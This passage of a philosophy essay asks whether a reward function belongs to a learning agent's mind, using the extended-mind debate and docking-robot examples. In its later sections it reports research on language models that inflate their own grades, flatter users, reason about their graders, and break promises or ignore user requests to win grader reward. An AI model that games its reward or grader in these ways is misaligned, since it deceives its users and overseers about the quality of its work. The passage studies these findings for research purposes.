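The parity argument assumes that an animal's evaluation of reward is cognitive. Most readers will probably accept this because the process takes place largely in the brain, but many processes in the body aren't cognitive. Digestion affects what a rat learns about food, yet nobody counts it as thinking, and the hunger hormone ghrelin doesn't seem to be cognitive either. Perhaps innate reward circuitry is just another cause of learning that happens to be in the skull. If so, we would hesitate to call it cognitive, and the parity principle would give us no reason to count the reward function as part of the agent.

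Clark and Chalmers offer a partial answer. Replying to critics who equate the cognitive with the conscious, they list skill acquisition among the non-conscious processes that play a crucial role in cognition. A rat that learns to press a lever acquires a skill, and it can't do so without some evaluation of what the lever brings. This shows that reward evaluation contributes to something cognitive, though an opponent could reply that ghrelin does too.

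A better answer is that the evaluation seems to involve estimating. On Keramati and Gutkin's model, saccharin can make the brain overestimate how much good a mouthful will do. A process that can get something wrong about the world is a better candidate for cognition than a hormone level is. But this answer doesn't help with the docking robot, because its reward function turns one bit into a 1 and makes no estimate that could be wrong.

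Defenders of the extended mind have another way to separate parts from mere inputs, which Colombetti and Roberts take from Clark's later work. The test is whether an arrangement was selected or maintained because it helps the system think. If the sound of rain on a window helps somebody's thoughts flow, Clark says the rain is only a helpful backdrop. But if engineers build a robot that uses the sound of rain to time its problem-solving operations, he thinks it may be useful to count the whole timing mechanism among the robot's cognitive routines. He finds the case stronger still for a robot that has evolved to spit stored water onto a plate and time itself by the sound.

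Innate reward circuitry probably passes this test. Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for reward functions that serve an animal's fitness models how evolution could have selected that circuitry. The laboratory's server also passes, since it exists only to make the robot learn. But the test is generous, because the robot's battery charger also exists to keep the robot working. To exclude it, one would have to explain why supplying rewards helps a robot think in a way that supplying electricity doesn't.

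The parity principle can also be used to argue for a smaller mind, the opposite of what Clark and Chalmers intended. They mention a suggestion by Herbert Simon, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, that internal memory is effectively an external resource, which the real processes of thought search much as they search the environment. They grant that this treats inner and outer alike, but suspect that it makes the mind too small for most people's tastes. It does seem strange to say that Inga's memory is not part of her mind, but it is much less strange to say that neither the chip nor the server is part of the robot's mind. This view of rewards fully respects the parity principle because it treats the chip and the server alike.

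### How much similarity is enough

Even if reward evaluation in animals is cognitive, the argument also requires that an external reward function do the same thing for a machine, and "the same" can be more or less strict. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, uses experiments on how people remember pairs of words to argue that external memory fails a strict test of sameness.

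In one kind of experiment, people memorise a list of married couples, so that on hearing "John" they can answer "Sally". The experimenters then announce that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and that John's wife is now Mary. People learn the new list more slowly than the old one because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem, since the old page doesn't interfere with the new one. In a 1969 experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, some people made up their own sentences to connect pairs such as "cow" and "ball", while others read sentences they were given. Those who made up their own remembered the pairs better. There is no reason to expect the same difference among people who can look the pairs up.

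Rupert considers testing the person and the notebook together, the comparison that Colombetti and Roberts recommend. He doesn't think it helps, because the person with the notebook would still just find the right page and read out the answer. Someone could perhaps build an external store that imitated the quirks of human memory, but he asks why these quirks would then be unavoidable in internal memory and optional outside it. He concludes that internal memory and external aids are different kinds of thing for the purposes of science, and he prefers the embedded view, on which thinking depends on such aids but doesn't include them.

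Rupert does not discuss reward, but his question also applies to it. How much a rat values food depends on its hunger and thirst, whereas the docking robot gets a reward of 1 for every docking. An engineer could make the robot more like the rat by having its reward depend on battery charge, but she could also remove that dependence later. The rat cannot stop losing interest in food when it is full, so here too the internal system cannot avoid a feature that is optional in the external one.

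The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raise a similar objection. They doubt that there could be a science of extended minds, because notebooks, photographs and brains have so little in common as mechanisms, and because biological memory shows regularities that external aids don't. Clark replies that processes inside the head may themselves be "a motley crew". For example, conscious seeing and the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand arguably involve quite different computations, yet nobody denies that both are part of the mind. He suspects that external processes differ from internal ones no more than internal ones differ among themselves. This suspicion is reasonable in the case of reward, given Butlin's doubt that people have a single reward function.

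Still, some description has to group these varied processes together. "Produces a number that changes what the system will do" covers the rat's brain and the server, but it also covers a speed camera, at least if the drivers count as part of the system. A description this broad makes the similarity easy to establish but the conclusion less interesting.

Even if the server in version B is unlike a rat's hypothalamus, it computes exactly the same rewards as the chip in version A, so a defender could avoid Rupert's objection by arguing from the chip instead of the rat. The argument would then have to assume that the chip's reward function is part of the robot's cognitive system, and few people are as sure of that as they are about a rat's brain. Starting from the rat makes it fairly easy to believe that the internal process is cognitive, but hard to believe that the external one is similar.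 The argument needs a case in which both claims are plausible, such as a robot with a rich internal evaluation of reward and a twin that does the same evaluation on a server. Engineers could build such a pair, but the docking robots do not evaluate reward in this rich way.

### Different rewards, the same best behaviour

One might hope to show that two systems have the same reward function by watching what they do. A mathematical result from 1999, due to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, shows why this is difficult. They asked how a designer could add extra rewards to help an agent learn without changing which policy is best. Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

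F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole journey these additions cancel almost completely. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which is multiplied by γ because it comes one step later. Its −γΦ(s₁) then cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step, and the same happens at every later step. If the journey ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the additions don't change which policy is best.

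We can apply this to a slightly longer trip by the docking robot. It starts in a corridor, moves to a doorway, and from there can reach the charger, which ends the trip. Let γ be 0.9, and let the original reward function give 1 for docking and 0 for everything else. Let the doorway have a potential of 1, and the corridor and the charger a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
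|---|---|---|
| Corridor to doorway | 0 | 0.9 |
| Doorway to charger | 1 | 0 |
| Staying in the doorway | 0 | −0.1 |
| Doorway back to corridor | 0 | −1 |

Going straight to the charger gives a discounted return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original function and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 under the new one. Under the new function, a robot that received 0.9 at the doorway and then stayed there forever would lose 0.1 at each later step. The discounted losses would add up to 0.9, making its total return 0. Docking is therefore best under both functions, even though the new one gives no reward for it.

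The two robots may learn at different speeds. Suppose each estimate now moves halfway towards the reward received plus 0.9 times the best estimate available at the next position. If all the estimates start at 0, a single trip raises the shaped robot's estimate for approaching the doorway to 0.45, while the original robot's is still 0, a difference that a patient observer might notice in their behaviour. But if the original robot starts with an estimate of 1 for everything it can do in the doorway, its first trip also raises its estimate for approaching the doorway to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.45. From then on, the differences between the estimates for the options are the same for both robots on every trial. If the robots choose by those differences, they will behave identically, and the observer can't tell whether a robot gets a reward in the doorway or started with higher estimates there.

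This only slightly weakens the claim that the server is part of the robot's cognitive system. That claim requires the robot to have some reward function that does the right kind of job, and the engineers can read the program to see which one it is. The conclusion about desire faces a bigger problem. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the shaped robot apparently wants to reach the doorway and has no desire to dock. Pober notes that Arpaly and Schroeder also recognise aversive desires, which belong to a punishment system parallel to the reward system, so the shaped robot may also be averse to staying in the doorway. Yet it goes to the charger as reliably as the other robot does. Most people would say that both robots want to dock, if they want anything, and that one of them gets extra guidance on the way.

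A reward theorist can accept the odd result, since Quinn's Radioman was meant to show that behaviour is not enough for desire. The reply is consistent, but it means that a program on a server could determine what a robot wants when nothing in the robot's behaviour does. Clark and Chalmers, by contrast, counted Otto's notebook because its contents affected where he went.

### Extending desire

Convincing examples of desires that extend beyond the body would strengthen the conclusion about desire. The literature suggests a few examples, but none is much like a reward function. Clark and Chalmers mention in passing a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals. In the foreword, Chalmers writes that his telephone "harbors my desires", because he calls up a memo of his favourite dishes when he orders at a local restaurant. He adds that there is something to be said for extended desires,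 emotions and several other states, and that a person whose surroundings always nudged them towards happiness or sadness might have something like an extended mood.

The memo is not a very good example of an extended desire. If Chalmers stopped liking dumplings and forgot to update his telephone, the memo would be wrong about what he liked. That makes it look like a stored belief about his desires, which is also what the waiter has. A server that gives the robot 1 for docking isn't recording a preference the robot has somewhere else, so there is nothing for its reward function to be wrong about. Pober makes a related point about the brain. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the part of the reward system that registers received reward cannot misrepresent how much the animal is getting, because registering an amount is what makes it the amount received. If this carries over to machines, the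 server is a better candidate for an extended desire than the telephone. The defender could also use this point to answer those who compare the server to a sense organ, since a sense organ can be mistaken. De Font-Reaulx would disagree, since he treats reward signals as evidence that can mislead.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Colombetti and Roberts quote, objects to extended desires in general. He finds it hard to believe that Otto could keep his longings and preferences in a notebook, as if he had to look up whom he was attracted to. He thinks a notebook might remind Otto of what he wants but can't replace the wanting, which has a bodily and felt side. Colombetti and Roberts agree that it would be absurd for Otto to stand in front of a Kandinsky, read in his notebook that Kandinsky is his favourite painter, and only then admire the picture. But they think Sterelny asks too much of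 the notebook, because the external part doesn't have to feel anything as long as it and the person are together in a state we would recognise as emotional. They conclude that anyone who accepts extended cognition should accept that emotions, moods and even character traits can extend too, but they don't try to persuade people who reject it.

Their reply works best for people, who can supply the feeling themselves. Neither the docking robot nor the server has feelings to contribute, so the combined system has none. This wouldn't trouble Arpaly and Schroeder, who don't define desire by feeling. But it means that the parity argument gets less support from the work on extended emotion than one might have expected, and depends almost entirely on the reward-based theory.

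Clark and Chalmers's case of Twin Otto provides a test of the theory. Suppose two new robots of version B are identical inside, with all their estimates at 0. One is connected to a server that rewards docking and the other to a server that rewards wandering. If the servers help to realize the robots' desires, the robots want different things before either has moved. But they will behave identically on the first trial. Otto and Twin Otto walk to different streets as soon as they consult their notebooks, whereas the robots begin to behave differently only after their rewards have changed their estimates. By then they differ internally, and that difference is enough to explain what they do next.

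Pober's revised theory seems to describe the new robots more naturally. On his account, a desire for something is a standing state in which the reward system responds to cues that predict it, and the brain must already connect the cue with the thing. In the longer trip, the doorway is such a cue for docking. A new robot has not yet connected the doorway with the charger, so it does not yet desire to dock, however much reward the server would give for docking. After a few trips, the robot has made this connection and stores it on board.

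The theories also disagree when a server changes. Suppose the simple robot has learned to dock, and overnight somebody edits the server to give 0 for docking. In the morning the robot heads for the charger. If desire depends on received reward and the server helps to realize that desire, the robot stopped wanting to dock during the night and now goes there without wanting to. On Pober's view, it still wants to dock, and the desire will fade over the next few trials as the estimate falls.

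Arpaly and Schroeder's account of addiction is a precedent for the first description. As Pober reports their view, the addict's reward system predicts more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. They conclude that the addict's behaviour does not come from intrinsic desire, which may reduce the addict's responsibility for it. Whether or not this is right about addiction, it is odd to say the same of a robot that simply has not yet registered a change to its reward function. The oddity does not depend on the distance to the server, because if somebody had edited the chip in version A overnight, the robot would have set off for the charger in the same way, and there would be the same reason to say that it still wanted to dock.

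## The coupling conditions applied to a reward function

If the reward function on a docking robot's server changes overnight, the robot still heads for the charger in the morning, because it acts on its stored value estimates without consulting the server. Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended belief depend heavily on Otto's habit of consulting his notebook before he acts, which the robot lacks.

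### Four features of Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when its contents are relevant. He can get at the information easily. He automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They are confident that the first three features matter, but they doubt that the fourth is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

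Clark and Chalmers think that as a case meets these conditions less fully, the word "belief" applies to it less clearly, and sometimes there may be no definite answer. Clark later restated the first three conditions and applied them to examples. He concluded that a neural implant meets them and a book in his home library doesn't. Mobile access to Google also fails, in his view, because people don't automatically believe what they find there.

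The coupling conditions are about belief, so applying them to a reward function requires deciding what would count as consulting or endorsing it.

### An image generator that asks people

The closest published precedent is Helliwell's *Can AI Mind Be Extended?* (2019), though it doesn't involve reward. Helliwell assumes that an artificial system can have a mind and argues that a human being could then be an extension of it. Her example is Ganbreeder, which produces images using a network trained on photographs. It shows a user several images, the user picks the most interesting one, and Ganbreeder generates variations on it and asks the user to choose again.

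Helliwell suggests that Ganbreeder could believe that a certain image is interesting, and that the user's choice helps to fix this belief. The user's input is constant, because Ganbreeder uses it whenever it prepares the next set of images. The input is also accessible, because it goes straight into the system, and Ganbreeder accepts it without checking. The fourth condition, past endorsement, fails because every image is new, so Ganbreeder can't already have endorsed the user's choice about it, even though it has relied on its users before. Helliwell sets this condition aside because Clark and Chalmers were unsure of it.

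She also considers the objection that Ganbreeder has many users, whereas Otto has one notebook. She replies that the users all answer through one channel and the system doesn't distinguish between them. If some of them answer carelessly, Ganbreeder has false beliefs, as Otto would if he copied an address wrongly.

A user's choice in Ganbreeder differs from a reward because the system prompts the user for it and uses it to determine what to generate next. If the user picks a castle instead of a dog, the next images are variations on the castle. A reward signal arrives after an action and changes how likely the learner is to repeat it. Helliwell does not suggest that the user's choice changes the generator itself. Developers could record the choices and train the generator with a reward of 1 for each chosen image and 0 for the others, and each click would then both guide the next images and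 supply a reward. But Ganbreeder resembles Otto because the user's choices guide its next step, which most reward functions do not do.

### Four learners

The conditions give different results for learners that get their rewards in different ways. Four examples are an agent that learns Ms. Pac-Man from the emulator's score, a robot that computes its reward on board from its battery charge and keeps learning for as long as it runs, a docking robot whose trainer presses a button when it docks neatly, and a language model that developers trained with an answer checker and then released with a frozen policy.

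| Learner | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agent in training | In every update | To the reward signal only | Trivially | No |
| Battery robot that never stops learning | In every update | To the reward signal only | Trivially | No |
| Robot with a trainer and a button | While she is watching | To the reward signal only | Trivially | No |
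| Released model with a frozen policy | No | No | Nothing to endorse | No |

During training, the Ms. Pac-Man agent relies on its reward function about as heavily as it could, since every change to its policy depends on the score. Clark regards portability as the important difference between a Tetris player's rotation button, which stays with the console, and an implant, which goes wherever the player goes. This difference doesn't matter for the Ms. Pac-Man agent unless somebody moves the agent to another game, because it otherwise operates only in its own.

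Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook, whereas the agent always acts before it gets its reward. The reward function therefore meets the condition only if constant use in learning is enough. The same is true of the battery robot's reward function, although it is inside the robot's casing. Anyone who uses the literal wording to exclude the emulator must also exclude the robot's on-board function.

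The trainer is a less constant resource because she isn't always present. If the software records her silence as a reward of 0, one unwatched docking lowers the robot's estimate from 0.875 to 0.4375, and a second lowers it to about 0.22. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower, but this doesn't give him a false belief about the museum's address. Clark and Chalmers allow occasional disconnections like this, and the engineers could make the trainer's absence equally harmless by skipping the update whenever she is away.

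Clark and Chalmers also allow that one person can be part of another's mind if there is enough trust, reliance and access, as in an unusually interdependent couple. If a second trainer takes over at weekends, Helliwell's point about a single channel applies, since the robot receives a 1 whoever presses the button. However, the reward function here is a disposition to press the button, and two trainers may disagree about what counts as neat, in which case the robot learns from a mixture of standards that neither trainer holds.

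None of the four learners has ever endorsed its reward function, so they all fail the condition of past endorsement. But nobody endorses an innate liking for food, so the condition would exclude innate human rewards too. This seems a stronger reason to drop the condition here than the ones Clark and Chalmers give. The condition does fit acquired goals, such as becoming a lawyer, which Juechems and Summerfield's student decided to do.

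### A number instead of an entry

Otto opens his notebook and reads "53rd Street", but the docking robot only receives a 1, which many different rules could have produced. The server might reward docking, docking before noon, or touching anything metal. Suppose the robot can do ten things and the reward function gives each of them either 0 or 1, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. Each new thing the robot tries halves the number that fit its experience, leaving 128 after three tries. It can find out how the function treats the other seven things only by doing them. If Otto's notebook worked this way, he would read "wrong" in it when he arrived at 51st Street and "right" when he arrived at 53rd.

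Clark and Chalmers discuss a milder difficulty of this kind, in which a character named Lucy has only a weak connection between her memory and the rest of her mind. They say she still believes whatever she can retrieve, but they would be more reluctant to say so if she struggled to retrieve it and had mixed results. The docking robot seems closer to the second case.

On the other hand, Clark counts some knowledge that people can reach only indirectly. Someone who has learned a poem by rote may have to recite five lines to get to the sixth, and may not understand the language. A learner's access to its reward function is similarly indirect. But the person can recite the five lines before using the sixth, whereas the robot has to dock to find out what reward it gets for docking.

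A better defence is that a learner doesn't need the whole function. To update its estimates, it needs only a number for what has just happened, and it gets that number immediately. Putting the function on board wouldn't give it any more information, because the learning rule can't read the code on a chip next to it, just as a rat can't inspect its hypothalamus. The reward signal is therefore accessible enough for learning, but it still differs from Otto's notebook entry, which tells him where to go next.

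A version C of the docking robot that stores no estimates would remove that difference. Before each trial it sends both options to the server, gets back 1 for docking and 0 for wandering, and takes the option with the higher number. A twin robot connected to a server with the opposite numbers wanders on its first trial, much as Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. Version C consults the function before acting and can look up options it has never tried, so it meets the first two conditions about as well as Otto does. Whether meeting them makes the server part of the robot is a separate dispute.

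Version C no longer learns, so "reward function" may be the wrong name for what its server computes. But an engineer could build a robot that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the server to score those predictions before it chooses. The extended-mind argument is much stronger for such a robot than for the usual kind of learner.

### Trust without the option of doubt

Otto trusts his notebook although he could distrust it. Clark says that if someone began to tamper with the notebook and Otto became cautious, it would stop being a proper part of his cognitive economy. The docking robot can't become cautious, because its rule moves the estimate halfway towards whatever number arrives. If a fault made the server send 50 for a docking, the estimate would jump from 0.875 to 25.4375. The robot endorses its reward only in the sense that a light bulb could be said to endorse its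 switch, so the endorsement condition, read this way, isn't much help in deciding what belongs to a mind.

A defender can use Clark's reply to Sterelny, who argued that things outside our bodies are too open to sabotage and deception to be parts of our minds. Clark proposes that the less an agent guards against deception through a channel, the more that channel is like an internal one. He suggests that stage magic works because people use the visible scene as a substitute for memory and don't keep checking it. By this measure, the docking robot's reward channel is as internal as a channel could be.

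However, Clark has in mind agents that have defences and relax them in some places. Suppose the engineers add a filter, so that the robot ignores any reward above 1. The faulty 50 then leaves the estimate at 0.875. The robot now accepts a reward of 1 because that reward has passed a check, which is a little more like Otto's trust, yet by Clark's measure its reward channel is less internal than before. For a machine this simple, it is probably better to say that the condition doesn't apply than that the machine meets it. Ganbreeder has the same problem, since it accepts its users' input without question only because it has no means of checking it.

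Very easy access can also defeat the purpose of a reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a model that writes an answer, grades it between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. "Wireheading" here means getting reward without doing what the reward was for. A model that honestly grades its answer 0.6 earns 0.6, but it could earn 1 for any answer, however bad, by grading it 1. Grades were inflated in the experiments, as this reasoning predicts.

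The self-grading model has complete access to its reward and accepts it automatically. Twin Otto ends up on the wrong street when he writes down a false address, but the model receives no penalty in training for a false grade. So a learner can satisfy the conditions on access and endorsement better than Otto does, even when nothing evaluates its behaviour. Yet reward functions seemed like candidates for parts of a mind because they evaluate behaviour.

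### After learning stops

Suppose the engineers switch off the docking robot's learning after its third docking. Its estimates stay fixed at 0.875 for docking and 0 for wandering. Even if the engineers then make the server reward wandering or penalize docking, or unplug the server, the robot will still prefer the charger.

Clark and Chalmers wanted to distinguish this kind of external dependence from the kind they proposed. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had argued that what people's thoughts are about can depend on their surroundings. Someone who grew up with water and is suddenly moved to a planet with a different liquid that looks and tastes the same still has thoughts about water because of her history, but that history makes no difference to what she does when she is thirsty. Clark and Chalmers require the external thing to play an active part in the present. The reward function did so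 while the docking robot was learning, but now it is only part of the robot's history.

Clark and Chalmers concede in a footnote that constant use and past endorsement seem to make belief depend partly on the past. They suggest that one could remove this historical element, or keep it as long as features of the present matter most. Clark is firmer in his later paper, where he says that a resource counts because of its current role in guiding reasoning and behaviour, rather than its place in somebody's development. Everything that currently guides the frozen robot is inside the robot.

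The frozen robot might be compared to Inga when she is asleep. Clark and Chalmers say that she still has her beliefs, although she can't use them. The comparison fails if the robot will never resume learning, but it works for a robot that acts on a frozen policy during the day, records what it does, and updates its estimates from the server every night. If the server's reward function changed at noon, that robot's behaviour would change by the next morning or soon after.

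Some language models are closer to the robot that learns at night, because developers can use feedback from a released model to train its next version. The opinion post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames GPT-4o's excessive flattery on training with clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on OpenAI's website. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had made the flattery much worse. Users were in effect pressing a reward button, though most probably didn't think of it that way. This shows that a model can stay connected to a source of reward after release, but not that any copy of it learns during a conversation. Other deployed systems may learn more continuously, and the conclusion about frozen policies wouldn't apply to them.

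### Turner's argument about reward

Even while learning continues, a reward function could shape what an agent does without the agent aiming at reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued this in 2022, mainly with policy-gradient methods in mind. These methods directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act and don't require it to store estimates of reward.

A policy-gradient docking robot could store a single number h, its leaning towards docking, and dock with probability

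p = 1/(1 + e^(−h))

After each docking, the learning rule adds r(1 − p) to h, where r is the reward. After each wandering, it subtracts rp. At the start, h is 0 and p is 0.5. A docking with a reward of 1 raises h to 0.5 and p to about 0.62, and a second raises h to about 0.88 and p to about 0.71. Wandering has a reward of 0, so it leaves h unchanged. The reward is only a multiplier in the update. The part of the robot that selects actions never receives it, and nothing in the robot predicts it.

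Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably responding to rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens those responses. If the robot later discovers that the button causes reward, it still has no habit of acting for the sake of reward, and the discovery gives it no reason to seize the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

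Turner rejects two arguments for the opposite view. The first argument relies on theorems which guarantee that certain learners will find the policy with the most reward. The theorems assume that the learner explores thoroughly, but a person can go through life without trying a drug that would have been intensely rewarding. The second is that training selects agents for getting reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people don't aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it, so if the goal in a maze is the only red object there, training favours agents that go to red things.

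Several alignment researchers accepted the distinction between what training rewards and what an agent aims at, and some said it was already familiar, but they thought Turner had drawn too strong a conclusion from it. They argued that when doing the task and earning reward differ, a network that understands its situation well will score better by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward, so training should favour that choice. They doubted that limited exploration would prevent this unless reward and success at the task almost always coincided. Others preferred to say that an agent *need not* aim at reward, since early in training it could come to aim at success, reward or both.

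Language models present a further difficulty because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore already have thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had missed this, and he regards the matter as empirical.

The reward-based theory of desire is compatible with much of Turner's argument. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, a robot for which docking is a reward wants to dock, which is different from wanting the number 1. The disagreement is about where the desire is. Turner's argument suggests that reward builds an agent's motives inside the network, which would make the reward function the origin of those motives and not a part of them.

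### Models that represent their graders

Recent evidence suggests that some language models think about what earns reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post that OpenAI also published, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that reasoning about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen increased during some of the reinforcement learning behind o3 and newer models. The increase appeared in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment.

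A model could mention a grader, the program that scores its outputs, without this affecting what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for an effect by training two copies of the same model further on invented articles, memos and other documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that everybody else wanted the same.

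Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Experiments on neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also found a growing tendency to choose what the grader rewards, averaged over 14 sets of tasks.

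These results are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning never produces agents that pursue reward. They concern versions of the model that had no safety training, and mostly involve coding. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose, so the results aren't yet evidence of an intrinsic desire for reward.

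Models may also represent graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 had internal signs of awareness of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

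A model that represents its grader may still lack the kind of access to it that Otto has to his notebook. On Clark's account, Otto uses the notebook without having beliefs about it, whereas the late versions of o3 seem to form a belief about what the grader rewards and then act on that belief.

The models don't seem to endorse the grader's standard either. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose because it was clear, not because it was typical, a user asks for an odd number and the model gives an even one because it has seen that the grader rewards even numbers. The documents about the grader were false, but the models' beliefs still affected their behaviour. The grader therefore didn't have to exist as described, because what guided the models was inside them.

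Other representations are more like the docking robot's estimate. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. Fewer than 1 per cent of the model's units, which they call value neurons, were enough for this prediction. One model normally solved 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, but switching off the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer reduced its score to 37 per cent. Switching off random units had almost no effect, and switching off value neurons hardly affected the model's recall of facts.

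Xu and colleagues also found units whose activity tracked changes in the chance of success, rising when the model found a key step and falling when it made a mistake. In the docking robot, the gap r − Q corresponds to this activity. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with units that are unusually active anyway. If the finding holds up, a model can contain an estimate of its expected reward while no reward function is running. That would help Pober, who ties desire to expected reward, more than anyone who wants to find desire in the reward function. It may not be enough even for Pober, since someone can know that she is about to get a sum right without caring whether she does.

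### Desire during and after training

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory ties desire to learning from reward, and a frozen policy no longer learns. Freezing the policy is like cutting the wire to the switch in Pober's light bulb example. Strictly applied, the theory implies that the docking robot wanted to dock during training and stopped wanting to when the engineers switched off its learning, although it goes to the charger as reliably as before. It also implies that a developer could remove all of a model's intrinsic desires by freezing its policy before release.

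This is hard to believe. Clark discusses Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories but still wants to find his wife's killer. He isn't quite like a frozen policy, since he may still be able to learn from reward. But if he lost that ability too, most people would probably say that he still wanted to find the killer.

A defender of the extended view could say that the desire survives as a trace of past coupling. The estimate of 0.875 is about docking because of the rewards that produced it, just as a photograph is of the person who stood in front of the camera, so this history helps determine what the desire is for. But the person isn't part of the photograph, and the photograph stays the same if she moves away or dies. If the reward function is related to the desire in this way, the desire depends on it as thoughts depend on water in Putnam's example, and that kind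 of dependence isn't enough to make the reward function part of the agent's mind.

The simplest alternative is that the desire was on board all along, as the action-based theory implies and Pober's theory largely does. The desire then doesn't change when learning stops. The robot's last trip to the charger before the freeze and its first trip after it have the same explanation, an estimate of 0.875 for docking and 0 for wandering. It would be strange if the server was part of the desire that caused the earlier trip but not of the desire that caused the later one. Version C is different because it has no basis for choosing without its server.

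## Whether coupling makes the reward function a part or only a cause

Version C of the docking robot depends on its server, but depending on something doesn't make it a part. A diver can't stay under water without her air tank, but the tank isn't one of her organs. Clark and Chalmers's conditions describe how closely an agent is connected to an outside resource. Their critics doubt that any such connection, however close, could make the resource part of a mind.

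### The pencil and the pupil

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that defenders of the extended mind start from a causal connection between an object and a thinker and conclude that the object is part of the thinker's cognitive apparatus. They call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their opening joke illustrates it by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and giving what they take to be Clark's answer, that it was coupled to a mathematician. To show that the inference is invalid, they point out that neurons make muscles contract by releasing a chemical where the two meet. This connection is close and reliable, but the neurons aren't part of the muscle, and the release of the chemical isn't part of the contraction.

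School marks are similar to reward. Suppose a pupil's essays earn 5 out of 10 when they have long introductions and 8 when they don't, and she stops writing long introductions by the end of the year. The marks have changed how she writes, and perhaps what she wants from an essay. She looks at every mark as soon as she gets it and never doubts one. Still, nobody would say that the marks, or the teacher's standards, are part of her mind. The docking robot's server changes the robot's estimates in much the same way.

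Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* with a joke of his own, about a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex that thinks it sees a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. Single neurons don't think, but this one is still part of what the monkey sees with. Clark says he never meant that coupling makes a pencil or a notebook cognitive in itself, and he doubts that it makes sense to call a part cognitive at all. Coupling is supposed to settle which system an object belongs to. He adds that his critics need it for this too, because even if some objects are suited by their own nature to be parts of minds, something has to determine whether a particular one belongs to this mind, another, or none.

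This answers the objection that a server doesn't want anything. It is less helpful with the pupil, because there the question is which system the marks belong to. Clark uses the coupling conditions to distinguish the resources a system incorporates from those it merely uses. But the pupil's marks seem to meet those conditions about as well as the robot's rewards do.

A defender could say that the teacher's standards already belong to the teacher's own mind, whereas the server does not belong to any other mind. This difference disappears if the school replaces the teacher with a machine that marks multiple-choice tests for this pupil alone. The machine still seems to be something the pupil learns from and not a part of her. Perhaps that is because she, unlike the docking robot, has other ways to learn and could disagree with the machine. But it would be strange if the robot's server became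 part of its mind because the robot was too simple to learn in any other way.

O'Regan (2010), in *Re-Thinking the Extended Mind*, suggests a compromise. He thinks Clark and Chalmers's examples show at most that the machinery that enables mental states, such as the mechanisms that form beliefs, can extend outside the body, not that the beliefs do. O'Regan doesn't discuss reward, but a reward function is a good example of such machinery. His compromise would allow that it could be part of the robot's cognitive system without the robot's desires extending outside its body.

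### Meaning that nobody assigned

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a cognitive process depends on its own nature rather than on coupling, and that we therefore need a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They admit that psychology has no established one. They propose that cognitive processes are causal processes of certain kinds that involve non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on other minds assigning it. On their view, a thought about a tree is about a tree because it meets some natural condition, such as having the right causal relation to trees, whereas a stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would. They allow a cognitive process to include elements without meaning, comparable to punctuation marks, but require it to have some non-derived content.

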